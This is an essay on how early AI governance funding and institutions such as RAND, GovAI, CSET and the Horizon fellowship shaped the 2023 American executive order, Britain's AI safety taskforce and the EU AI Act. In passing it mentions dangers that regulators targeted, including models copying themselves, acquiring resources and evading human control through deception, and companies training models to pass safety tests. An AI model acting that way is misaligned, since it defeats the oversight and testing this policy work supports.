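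A company developing such a model, or intending to, had to tell the government about its training plans, who held the model's weights (its learned parameters), and how it protected the training and the weights from theft. It also had to hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for a system's flaws. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on certain dangers, including help with biological weapons and a model's ability to copy itself.

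The 10²⁶ threshold applied until the Commerce Department set more precise conditions. Alstott had described a model of that size as several times larger than any earlier AI system, so the rule targeted the next generation of models. Because it covered planned training, the government could learn about a model before it was trained.

The order's reporting rule for computing clusters was more lenient than RAND had proposed. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time, performs at most a few thousand trillion operations a second, so a cluster needed tens of thousands of them to reach the order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second. Matheny had suggested that reporting start at 1,000 chips, and Alstott at 10,000.

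The larger difference was that the order gave nobody the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model. The table compares Alstott's six recommendations with the order.

| Alstott's recommendation | The order |
| --- | --- |
| Make owners of large clusters report them, secure them and identify customers who run very large computations | Owners report clusters; Commerce proposes rules for cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models |
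| Require developers to protect frontier models from theft | Developers report what protection they have |
| Assess frontier models independently and hold back unsafe ones | Developers report test results |
| Create a safe harbour where companies can share safety problems | An advisory board covers AI in critical infrastructure, including incident response |
| Make gene synthesis providers identify their customers | A framework encourages providers to screen customers |
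| Require screening of synthetic genetic material for danger | The same framework encourages screening, and agencies that fund life-science research make its use a condition of funding |

Most of the order was about other subjects, including workers' rights, discrimination, privacy and the government's own use of AI. It cited NIST's framework for managing AI risks and the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which reflected the concerns of AI ethics groups. The network's influence on the safety rules therefore does not imply that it influenced the whole order.

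### How much of the order did RAND write?

Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised this question in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He cited a December 2023 Politico article, which reported that a senior information scientist at RAND (Alstott's title) and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting rules.

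A few days before Biden signed the order, Matheny acknowledged that RAND had helped the White House draft it. In the Politico report, a RAND spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. A spokesperson later said that Matheny himself had "no role" in crafting the order.

These accounts agree that RAND contributed but conflict over how much. "Initial recommendations" suggests that officials did most of the writing, while "substantial" drafts suggests that they started from RAND's text. The statement about Matheny fits either version, since Alstott and others could have done the work without him. But he had publicly asked for much the same rules, so he may have influenced them without helping to draft them.

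Cruz was a hostile source. He thought the order was an attempt to control speech, and he wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies. His reading of RAND's motives therefore deserves little weight, but his account of the drafting came from a news report that RAND disputed only in part. He also wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. The order covered most of the same subjects, but it replaced Alstott's strongest requirements with reports and incentives.

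The shared legal basis is stronger evidence of RAND's influence than the matching threshold. The largest models of early 2023 had taken somewhat more than 10²⁵ operations to train, so anyone who wanted a round number just above them might have chosen 10²⁶. But the Defense Production Act was not an obvious way to oversee AI developers, and Matheny proposed using it for these reports in April, before the order did so in October. Together with the reported drafts, this makes it likely that RAND shaped the rules.

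It is less clear how much of RAND's influence came from philanthropic spending before 2020. RAND had advised the government for 75 years and ran four research centres for it. Alstott had worked at IARPA, the White House science office and the National Security Council, so he didn't need a foundation's help to learn how officials worked. Matheny, a former senior intelligence official, already had access too, although the two years he spent building CSET with the 2019 grant probably made him better prepared.

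### The 2023 grants to RAND

Open Philanthropy first supported RAND under Matheny in April 2023. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2023) records a further grant of $10.5 million that October, for Matheny to spend at his discretion. He divided it among projects including a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for research on China, and a fund for research on emerging technology and security.

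According to Cruz's letter, the year's total was $16 million, so the April grant would have been about $5.5 million. Open Philanthropy also described a $2.5 million gift, made after April, for the training programme and the research fund. This may have been part of the October gift, which supported both. Open Philanthropy said it had been impressed by Matheny's work at IARPA, CSET and the White House.

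The October grant came too late to pay for much work on the order Biden signed that month. The April grant could have helped, but that is only an inference from the dates. In March, before either grant, Matheny had asked senators to consider tracking AI hardware.

### The paper on frontier AI regulation

While RAND worked on the rules, GovAI and its collaborators made the general case for having them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, and described three problems in regulating them.

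Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules for models that could be dangerous, not only those already known to be, because a regulator who waits for proof may act too late. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and a developer may not notice them before releasing a model. Even when the developer knows about them, it is hard to stop users from misusing a released model or to keep the model itself under control. Models can also spread quickly, and someone who obtains a copy can remove its safeguards.

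The paper proposed that a regulator first set safety standards and then get enough information from developers to see what they were building. The regulator would also need a way to enforce the standards, such as penalties or a requirement for a licence to release a model, and perhaps even to develop one. Developers would assess a model's risks before release, let outside experts examine it, decide how to release it based on the risks, and reassess it when new information appeared. The paper also warned that regulation could be excessive and hold back innovation, and said its definition of frontier AI was not precise enough for a law.

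Anderljung and colleagues published the paper on 6 July 2023. Four of its 24 authors were affiliated with GovAI, and eight with AI developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and the research arm of Cohere. Another had done the work as a contractor for OpenAI. The rest came mainly from universities and think tanks, with two from a law firm. According to a note in the paper, the listed authors did not necessarily agree with every claim. They thanked Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy for his comments.

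The companies' staff knew how developers trained and tested models, which outsiders could not easily learn. But their employers would also have to follow the rules, and large companies can afford licensing more easily than small competitors can. Officials therefore had reason to seek other opinions too, although this does not show that the proposals were wrong.

Officials soon heard about the paper. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, cited it in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in late July, and Samuel Hammond cited it to the House oversight committee in December, after Biden had signed the order. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI, the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety also cited it. These citations don't show that the paper influenced policy, since the witnesses may already have agreed with it and legislators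 may have ignored both the testimony and the paper.

The paper and the order also match closely. The paper's examples of dangerous abilities included making biological or chemical weapons, powerful cyberattacks and evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation". The order used almost the same phrase and gave similar examples, though it left out personalised disinformation and added nuclear and radiological weapons. But the paper's wording comes from an edition of 7 November, a week after the order, so the match alone cannot show who borrowed from whom.

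### Which ideas were older than ChatGPT?

Several concerns behind the order and the paper were older than ChatGPT. By 2021 GovAI researchers had written about technical standards and the risks of publishing AI research, a topic close to the paper's concern about the spread of models. Open Philanthropy had funded work on testing whether advanced systems are safe, and Saif Khan, then at CSET, had suggested monitoring AI chips. In 2022 other researchers showed that a drug discovery system could propose 40,000 toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. The frontier paper cited this as an early sign of the danger.

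The practical details came later. Over three testimonies between March and June 2023, Matheny moved from a vague suggestion to a threshold and a legal power. The frontier paper combined the older concerns into a proposal for regulators only that July. Nobody had a finished rule to hand over, so the early work seems to have helped mostly by giving people a head start on the subject, as Dafoe had predicted.

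GovAI itself had little presence in Washington. In early 2023 it ran a trial eight-week course on AI for people who worked in American policy or planned to. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, and Markus Anderljung met officials in Washington, and Anton Korinek, an economist affiliated with GovAI, spoke about AI's effects on jobs at one of the Senate's private forums.

### The companies' promises and Ben Buchanan

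Two weeks after the frontier paper appeared, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts; to share information about risks with governments and each other; and to protect unreleased model weights. They also promised to let outsiders report flaws, to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, and to publish what their systems could and could not do.

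Several of these promises resemble the paper's proposed standards, and three of the seven companies had staff among its authors. That does not show that the paper caused the promises, because the companies were already doing some of what they promised. OpenAI, for example, had published safety tests of GPT-4, some run by independent organisations. The promises publicly committed the companies to such testing, but the government could not fine a company for breaking its promise.

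Ben Buchanan, formerly of CSET, was the White House's special adviser on AI. His job put him close to both the July promises and the October order, so he probably worked on both. His role in the chip controls is better established. The Washington Examiner named it as one of his main achievements in the White House.

### The Horizon fellowship

The network reached Congress mostly through people. Remco Zwetsloot helped recruit staff for CSET in 2019 and found it easier to hire policy experts and teach them about AI than to hire technical experts who knew nothing about government. He thought the government was losing out as a result, and there were few programmes he could send the technical experts to. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that this experience led him to start what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

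Horizon gives its fellows about ten weeks of part-time training in policymaking. The fellows then talk to government offices and think tanks, and if both sides agree, Horizon pays for them to work there full-time for one or two years. In 2023 most fellows received $105,000 a year and a contribution to health insurance, while junior fellows, most of them recent graduates, received $70,000. Horizon kept the salaries modest to attract people willing to take government jobs afterwards.

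Open Philanthropy set up the programme and gave almost $3 million for the 2022 class. Horizon then became a separate organisation and spent $2.66 million in its first year. Its other donors included the Lonsdale family's fund.

By October 2023 more than a dozen fellows were working on AI policy. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised a Politico report on where they were:

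| Part of government | Where fellows worked |
| --- | --- |
| Senators' offices | Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Todd Young and Richard Blumenthal |
| Committees | House Science Committee and Senate Commerce Committee |
| Departments | Defense, Homeland Security and State |

Heinrich, Rounds and Young were the three senators who helped Chuck Schumer lead the Senate's work on AI. Blumenthal was promoting a licensing system, and the fellow in his office had come straight from OpenAI. These placements gave Horizon's fellows an unusually good chance to be heard.

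The placements are evidence of access, but they do not show what the fellows changed. Zwetsloot said that Horizon took no policy positions, refused money from donors who wanted a particular policy outcome, and had run independently of Open Philanthropy from the beginning. He said that fellows and their hosts decided what to work on. Some fellows worked on subjects far from frontier AI, such as the Russian biotechnology industry, and one helped run a federal programme that gave out COVID-19 tests and masks.

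Zwetsloot had an incentive to describe Horizon as neutral, because congressional offices might not accept fellows who came with an agenda. A programme can also influence policy through the kind of people it selects, without instructing them. But a junior member of a senator's staff usually has to persuade several other people before an idea gets into a bill. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation that recommended Horizon to donors, counted more than 50 placements and found that every fellow who had finished was still working in policy or public service. Founders Pledge considered it too early to judge the effect on fellows' careers with confidence.

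Horizon's first class began in 2022, so its fellows had little time to gain experience before ChatGPT. Horizon is one of the clearer cases where an earlier start could have helped, because a similar organisation founded in 2017 could have had former fellows in senior posts by 2023.

### Licensing and the missing law

A licensing system would have gone well beyond the executive order by requiring developers to get permission before building or releasing some models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable systems. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon made a similar proposal, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*.

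At the July hearing where Bengio testified, Blumenthal described the rules that he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley wanted. According to Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI*, these included licences for companies doing high-risk AI development, with testing and auditing by independent experts or, preferably, a new public body. He also wanted limits on some uses of AI in elections, labels on AI-generated content, and more openness about how models work. By October the two senators had announced a licensing plan.

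Senator Blumenthal's fellow from OpenAI may have helped with the plan, but Blumenthal hardly needed the fellow to learn about licensing, because Altman had already proposed it publicly to Congress. Altman's proposal drew far more attention than any think tank paper could have.

A more detailed proposal circulated that spring. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements* is unsigned and undated, but it refers to a government consultation that opened in April 2023. Its thresholds match those in Matheny's April testimony, and it divides the problem into hardware, creation and proliferation, much as Alstott did in September. It therefore probably came from RAND, and possibly from Alstott.

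The proposal would have required a licence at each of three stages. Anyone who gathered more than about 1,000 advanced AI chips would have needed one, and would have had to secure the chips and report large training runs. A developer would have needed a second licence to train a very powerful model and a third to release it, after independent tests. Each stage was meant to cover gaps in the others. A check on release alone would come too late if thieves had already stolen the model, because once a model is online, copies spread and nobody can recall them. Checks on training would be easy to evade if nobody knew who had the chips.

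The rules would have been stricter for publishing a model's weights than for releasing a chatbot, because a company can correct a chatbot later. The stricter rules would have seriously burdened developers who share their models openly. By its own account, the proposal could not realistically control the many people who might modify a published model with a small amount of computing.

The proposal also considered which laws the government could use. The part of the Defense Production Act that lets a president demand information from industry could support the tracking of chips and perhaps of training, a use the proposal called "novel, though credible". Existing laws on nuclear secrets and exports might support some licences, but they would be hard to enforce. The government could also attach conditions to federal contracts and grants, which would take about two years. A full licensing system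 would need new powers from Congress, with criminal penalties for companies that ignored it.

Matheny argued for part of this in public. *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (GlobeSt, August 2023) reported his view that a federal regulator could track and license large concentrations of AI chips, because few companies could afford them.

The government adopted the reporting requirements that the proposal had described as possible under existing law, but none of the licences. The 2022 chip controls had also relied on existing executive powers. In both cases, former officials with detailed plans could get results by persuading a fairly small number of people in the administration. Creating a licensing agency would have required winning votes in a divided Congress, where a fellow in a senator's office or a well-argued paper had much less influence.

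Congress did not pass the Blumenthal–Hawley plan or any other law on frontier AI in 2023. President Trump's order of June 2026 asked developers to give the government early access to new models voluntarily, and the American Institute of Physics noted that the order expressly did not create a licensing requirement. A federal law was still only a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that month, according to Fatima Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

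## What part did it play in Britain and the European Union in 2023?

In Britain, the early network had more influence on how the government built its AI safety institute than on the decision to build one. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and a few advisers chose the government's approach between April and June 2023, partly after talking to the heads of three AI companies. In the European Union, governments had been drafting rules for general-purpose AI since 2021, and GovAI and CSET had little visible part in that work.

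### How Britain changed course

For years British ministers had wanted existing regulators to deal with particular uses of AI, and had avoided rules for the technology itself. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), GovAI's history of British policy, traces this approach through official reports, most of them about problems such as bias and data protection. In the 2021 national AI strategy, ministers proposed some work on catastrophic risks, but only in a section near the end. They kept the same approach in a March 2023 white paper. They acknowledged that large language models might not fit it, but thought it "premature" to regulate them.

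The £100 million taskforce followed in April. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired a government research agency, helped design it on the model of Britain's COVID-19 vaccine taskforce, according to TIME. At this stage it was meant to give Britain its own AI capabilities and encourage people to adopt the technology, as well as make models safe.

According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on 24 May. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that he surprised them by moving from the economic benefits of AI to its risks, and that he asked why they had signed a statement comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published that statement six days later, on 30 May, so either they had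 signed it before the meeting or TIME's informants combined two conversations.

Accounts also differ on who suggested a summit. TIME reported that Sunak invited the executives to a summit Britain was already planning, whereas Ritchie and colleagues write that the executives argued Britain could lead one. A House of Lords committee had proposed a global summit in London on the ethics of AI in 2018. None of these accounts credits GovAI with the idea.

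In June, Sunak announced the summit and said that the three companies would give the government early access to their models. He refocused the taskforce on safety and put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. In a speech on 26 October, Sunak said that companies should not "mark their own homework", a phrase Hogarth had used the month before. He also announced that a permanent AI Safety Institute would continue the taskforce's work.

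At Bletchley Park the next week, nine companies agreed to work with governments to test new models before and after release, according to Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute* (2024). The countries also commissioned a scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and planned further summits. But Sunak had said in the same October speech that Britain would not rush to regulate, so the government's policy on legislation was much the same in November as in March.

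### Who built the taskforce

In June, the department's only frontier AI researcher was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a doctorate to join two months earlier. Hogarth tracked the taskforce's progress by adding up its researchers' years of experience with frontier AI. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported in September that this total had risen from three years to more than 50 in 11 weeks. By the end of October it was 150. A few senior recruits can raise such a total quickly, but the number of researchers also grew, and the institute had 23 technical researchers by February 2024.

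The table shows where some of the main people came from.

| Person | Role | Background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Technology investor and entrepreneur |
| Ollie Ilott | Director | Civil servant from the prime minister's office |
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board | Entrepreneur |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | University of Oxford |
| David Krueger | Helped plan the research | University of Cambridge |
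| Rumman Chowdhury | Work on social harms | Humane Intelligence, earlier Twitter |
| Jade Leung | Work on safety protocols and governance | OpenAI, earlier GovAI |

Leung is the only one of the seven with a clear link to GovAI. She finished her Oxford doctoral thesis on AI governance in 2019, while working with the centre, and then led OpenAI's work on governing very advanced AI. The taskforce announced her appointment on 30 October. In its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) recommended her thesis but introduced her as a recruit from OpenAI and did not mention GovAI.

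According to Perrigo (2024), Jade Leung took a large pay cut to join the government, where she recruited staff and oversaw the design of tests for dangerous abilities. The AI Security Institute reported that she was its chief technology officer by May 2024. Her career is probably the best British evidence for Allan Dafoe's argument that early research is valuable mainly for the people it trains. It also shows that a researcher who leaves for an AI company can still end up in government. But she arrived after Sunak had decided on the taskforce, the summit and the institute, so she could affect how the institute worked but not whether it existed.

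The taskforce drew more heavily on technical safety groups than on governance centres. Its first researchers included people who had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and three American safety organisations: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Open Philanthropy had funded all three, though mainly for technical research. The advisory board included Paul Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center had a team, ARC Evals, that tested whether models could copy themselves and acquire resources. It also included Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

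ARC Evals, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety were also among the taskforce's 11 partner organisations by the end of October. RAND was another, through Jeff Alstott and Christopher Mouton, so Alstott was helping the British taskforce at about the time RAND was advising the White House on its executive order. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to guide technology, lent its two founders. One, Divya Siddarth, had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*. Other partners, such as the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, had no obvious connection to the early governance network.

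Even with these recruits, the government learned some things by making mistakes. In June, the companies had promised "early or priority access" without settling what it meant. When the government then asked for the models' weights, the companies refused to hand over their most valuable property. Officials soon found they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and privately admitted they should not have asked for the weights, according to TIME.

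The government also worried that companies could watch the tests and train their models to pass them. The two sides agreed that the companies would keep no logs of the tests and would not ask testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers would not type in classified information. They could instead ask about a harmless virus, for example, because a model that could give expert help with it could probably help with a dangerous one too. A larger technical team in May might have worked out much of this before the first request, but it would not have given Britain legal power to demand access.

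### How much did GovAI contribute?

The Centre for the Governance of AI says it gave British policymakers extensive advice in 2023. Besides the memos and the staff it lent to the technology department, it published a blog post on what the summit should achieve and spoke there. It also surveyed experts on 50 possible safety practices for AI companies and shared the results with officials. The government published its own overview of companies' safety practices before the summit, as ministers told the UK Parliament, so the survey at least covered a subject officials needed to understand.

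Official documents confirm little of this beyond GovAI's attendance. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists GovAI as one of many participants, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. The taskforce did not name GovAI as a partner in either of its 2023 reports. These omissions are only weak evidence against GovAI's account, since governments seldom publish who wrote a memo or lent staff. It is more revealing that Ritchie and colleagues, writing for GovAI two years later, mention its part in the events of 2023 only by citing its papers.

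GovAI's advice on the summit is easier to check because GovAI and the UK government both published their aims. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, by Garfinkel and Heim, reported ideas from a workshop that GovAI held without the government. A later blog post, *On the UK Summit*, dates their proposal to 10 July. The government announced its objectives on 4 September.

| Idea from GovAI's workshop | Government objective | Result in November |
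| --- | --- | --- |
| A joint statement on extreme risks | A shared understanding of the risks | The Bletchley Declaration |
| First steps towards new international institutions | A process for international collaboration | An international scientific report and advisory panel |
| Promises from AI companies | Measures that organisations should take | Agreement on government testing |
| A showcase for British AI policy | A showcase for AI used for good | The launch of the AI Safety Institute |
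| Annual summits | A process for international collaboration | Further summits in South Korea and France |

The match is close, but most of these are things almost anyone would want from a diplomatic summit, and officials were hearing similar advice from several places. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* also began with a common understanding of the risks. In *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit*, a staff member at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy group, described a couple of months of conversations about the summit's aims with people inside and outside government.

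GovAI's advice on China was more distinctive. Several people at its workshop thought the summit might be the only chance to include China, which bodies such as the G7 leave out, and that China would be more willing to accept rules it had helped to write. At least one participant disagreed, arguing that China's presence could make the talks less productive. Sunak invited China, against the wishes of some in his own party, and China endorsed the declaration. His team argued that an agreement without China would mean much less. This fits GovAI's argument, but Sunak wanted a global agreement and could have reached the same conclusion without GovAI.

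GovAI may also have influenced the government's vocabulary. When the government announced the summit in June, it said the event would cover "frontier systems". *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared in July, and two months later the taskforce added "Frontier" to its name. Officials may have seen drafts of the paper before June, or picked up the term from the AI companies, several of whose staff helped write the paper.

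### The prime minister and his advisers

Sunak's personal interest explains more of the British response than GovAI's advice does. Gill's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* called the summit "a big play by the prime minister". Sunak could create a taskforce, appoint its head and send it a senior official from his own office without new legislation. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, recruited Rajkumar, whom Hogarth credited with influencing many of the government's efforts on frontier AI. Clifford, who led the negotiations at Bletchley, had no known background in the early governance institutions.

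Hogarth had thought about AI policy for years without belonging to GovAI or CSET. In 2018, the AI Now Institute noted, he asked whether the government should have stopped Google from buying DeepMind. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Henry de Zoete, the prime minister's AI adviser, had been a technology investor, according to the AI Security Institute. He later co-wrote a memo with GovAI's director and others, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), but that does not show that GovAI influenced him in 2023.

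The wider network could also have reached Sunak through other people. New Statesman (2026) reported that Hassabis briefed him in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. Dafoe had advised Hassabis before joining DeepMind. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement that apparently worried Sunak, had received money from Open Philanthropy. These routes probably did more to put extreme risks on his agenda than any GovAI memo. But nobody has shown that Dafoe helped with the briefing, and Hassabis, who had been building AI companies for more than a decade, did not need GovAI to form a view.

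### How general-purpose AI entered the European law

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 fitted general-purpose models badly, and member states took up the problem that autumn in the Council, where they negotiate EU laws. In November, Slovenia, which was chairing the talks, added an article that would have spared developers of general-purpose systems most duties. Those duties would instead have fallen on any company that adapted a system for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants.

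France took over the chair in 2022 and reversed this approach. In May it proposed that developers should meet many of the high-risk requirements themselves if others might use their systems in high-risk ways. The Council adopted its common position on 6 December 2022, keeping the principle but leaving the Commission to work out the details. ChatGPT had been released six days earlier, far too recently to have prompted the rules.

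The Future of Life Institute was one of the first groups to press for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose systems. It argued in 2021 that leaving them out would put the duties on smaller European companies that built products on models they could not inspect or change. The Institute shared the early network's concern with catastrophic risk, and Open Philanthropy had contributed to its first research grants in 2015, but it also had large donors of its own. Microsoft and Google wanted most of the responsibility to stay with the businesses that deployed the models. OpenAI told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system.

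AI ethics groups joined in after ChatGPT appeared. In April 2023 Timnit Gebru, staff of the AI Now Institute and other researchers urged the EU not to exempt general-purpose AI. They were mostly worried about discrimination, privacy and the power of large companies, so support for regulating these models did not depend on believing that AI might cause human extinction.

The European Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. Ritchie and colleagues start their short account of the rules with this position, although the Council's drafts were already a year and a half old. Parliament wanted developers to give the businesses that built on their models enough information to use them properly, with exceptions for open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use and change. The Council, Parliament and the Commission then had to negotiate a single text, in what is known as a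 trilogue.

### The dispute of late 2023 and the threshold

By the autumn the negotiators were considering two levels of rules, with heavier duties for the few models powerful enough to pose a risk to society as a whole. In November France, Germany and Italy objected. They wanted binding rules only for uses of AI, and codes of conduct, without penalties at first, for companies that made the underlying models. France had a promising developer in Mistral, and Germany in Aleph Alpha. Both warned that strict rules would help their American rivals. Parliament's negotiators refused to leave the most powerful models to self-regulation.

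The sides reached a deal in December, after about three days of final talks. All developers of general-purpose models would have to document them and publish a summary of the training data, though open-source developers got some exemptions. Developers of models with systemic risk would also have to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law would presume systemic risk if a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

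Only a handful of models exceeded that threshold when negotiators proposed it, according to Ritchie and colleagues. Nearly every European developer would therefore have faced only the lighter duties, which probably made the deal easier for France and Germany to accept. The threshold also gave negotiators something they could measure while researchers still disagreed about how to test for dangerous abilities.

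There is little evidence that the early network chose the number for the EU's compute threshold. President Biden had signed his order less than six weeks before the deal, so the negotiators had a recent example to work from. GovAI had studied computing power as a basis for regulation, and in its annual report it credited Lennart Heim's research with shaping policy in the United States and Britain but did not mention the EU.

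In 2023 researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and elsewhere published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which argued that releasing models openly had usually been beneficial but might soon be too dangerous for some of the most capable ones. According to GovAI, the report was referred to in the trilogue. The final law makes a similar distinction, since its exemptions for open-source developers do not apply to models with systemic risk. But Parliament had already decided to treat open-source developers differently when the report came out, so at most the report could have helped to limit the exemption.

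### What each government could use

Britain mostly needed people with AI expertise. Sunak had money and the authority to set up a new body, but his technology department had about 1,500 civil servants and only one frontier AI researcher. A new recruit could begin work within weeks, and organisations that already knew how to test models could help before the government had a full team. Written advice was useful if someone in Downing Street or the department wanted it, and it did not have to be in legal language. Britain could therefore use help that arrived as late as October 2023.

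The EU needed legal text and people who could defend it through years of negotiation. The text had to define a general-purpose model, divide duties between its developer and the companies using it, and be acceptable to 27 governments and Parliament. Groups that had followed the AI Act since 2021, such as the Future of Life Institute, had an advantage in this work. GovAI published articles on the law's scope and risk management rules in 2023, but by then the Council had adopted its position and Parliament was close to finishing its own. Most of Open Philanthropy's early governance grants had gone to American and British institutions, which were better placed to supply White House officials or researchers in London than people who knew how to amend a European law.

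## Would more capacity before 2020 have changed the response of 2023?

More early capacity would probably have given governments better-designed rules and more people able to carry them out. It would have been much less likely to change which problems leaders took up or to get Congress to pass a law. These judgements can't be tested directly, so they rest on theories of how policy changes, a few comparisons, and guesses about what extra people would have done.

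### Why preparation should matter

The American political scientist John Kingdon set out the best-known theory of policy windows in 1984. He described three "streams" that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, people come to see a situation as something the government should fix. In the policy stream, experts develop proposals. The politics stream includes elections, public mood and pressure from interest groups. Major change needs all three to come together, and they seldom stay together for long.

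In this theory, preparation matters because the streams move at different speeds. Attention can shift to a problem within days, while a workable proposal takes years or decades to develop as experts criticise it, revise it and get used to it. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, concludes that it is too late to start designing a solution once politicians are paying attention, so people who want change do better to have a solution ready and look for a problem that suits it.

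Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs and compared them to surfers waiting for a big wave, which they can ride but not create. According to Cairney, later studies found that policy entrepreneurs sometimes have more influence in smaller countries and regions. They may also have more influence on a specialised subject within a large government. For example, only a few officials worked on chip export controls, whereas a licensing law would have needed hundreds of votes.

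Having a proposal ready does not guarantee its adoption. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, reviews research that divides the policy window into two steps. First a problem has to be matched with a proposal, and then supporters have to get the proposal past everyone who can block it. Expert preparation helps mainly with the first step. The same review cites Birkland's 1998 finding that a crisis does not automatically open a window. Whether it does depends partly on whether organised groups already exist that can make use of it. If that holds for AI, ChatGPT could have led to different policies had there been more such groups.

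Research on think tanks also supports starting early, though it suggests their influence is hard to trace. Carol Weiss argued in the 1970s that officials rarely base a decision on a single study, and that research gradually changes how they understand a subject. Andrew Rich later compared American debates on health care, telecommunications and taxes. He found that experts had the most effect before the final stage of a debate. In that final stage, politicians mostly wanted evidence for positions they already held. Experts also face strong competition from large technology companies. Khanal and colleagues, whom Signé cites, call these companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can influence all three streams at once, partly through lobbying and research funding.

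We can't use Kingdon's theory to estimate how much difference preparation makes, because it is flexible enough to fit almost any result. It can explain a prepared proposal's success by the streams coming together and its failure by one of them being missing. Cairney also complains that most scholars apply the theory superficially.

### The nuclear law that inspired the funder

The Nunn–Lugar Act, which Open Philanthropy used as its example of successful technology governance, fits the theory unusually well. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up. It had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory and over a million people working at nuclear facilities. Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, pointed out that if the Soviets kept control of 99% of 25,000 weapons, they would still lose 250. In early November, Ash Carter presented a foundation-funded report that offered a response. Senator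 Nunn recalled that it had an "astounding effect". He and Senator Lugar, who came from different parties, built a consensus in three to four weeks, and Congress passed the law before the end of the year.

AI in 2023 was a harder case. Nobody could count the dangerous models, and experts disagreed about whether to worry most about extinction, discrimination, lost jobs or competition with China. More research could not have settled all of this. Cairney distinguishes uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that evidence can reduce, from ambiguity, which exists when people can reasonably see the same problem in several ways. People mostly resolve ambiguity by persuasion. An AI licensing law would also have restricted some of the richest companies in the country, whereas the Nunn–Lugar Act spent public money abroad and put no duties on American companies.

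Open Philanthropy said it was not suggesting that AI risks resembled loose nuclear weapons. The case is better evidence for having experts available than for writing plans years ahead, because Carter's team already knew the subject and could write about it quickly.

### Reasons to expect a difference

Governments in 2023 lacked things that money could have bought, notably AI experts and concrete proposals. With another two or three years of work, for instance, *Frontier AI Regulation* might have defined frontier AI precisely enough for a law.

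Policy careers also take time. Open Philanthropy funded CSET in January 2019, several of its staff were in the White House by 2021, and the chip controls followed in October 2022. That took almost four years, even though some of these people had worked in government before. Someone who entered the field in 2017 would have had six years of experience by 2023, while the first Horizon fellows had about one year.

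Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy has since made a similar argument in *lukeprog's quick takes*, crediting most of the concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people who worked for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples include the chip controls, the network of government AI safety institutes and the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose models. He chose many of the grants, so he is judging his own work, but the histories of the chip controls and the American reporting rules fit his description.

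### Reasons to expect little

AI reached the top of the agenda in 2023 mainly because of ChatGPT and, to a lesser extent, public warnings, not because of the early institutions. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause, signed by Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio. Ian Hogarth then wrote a widely read article in the *Financial Times* about the race to build very powerful AI, and Sam Altman asked Congress for a licensing agency. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction.

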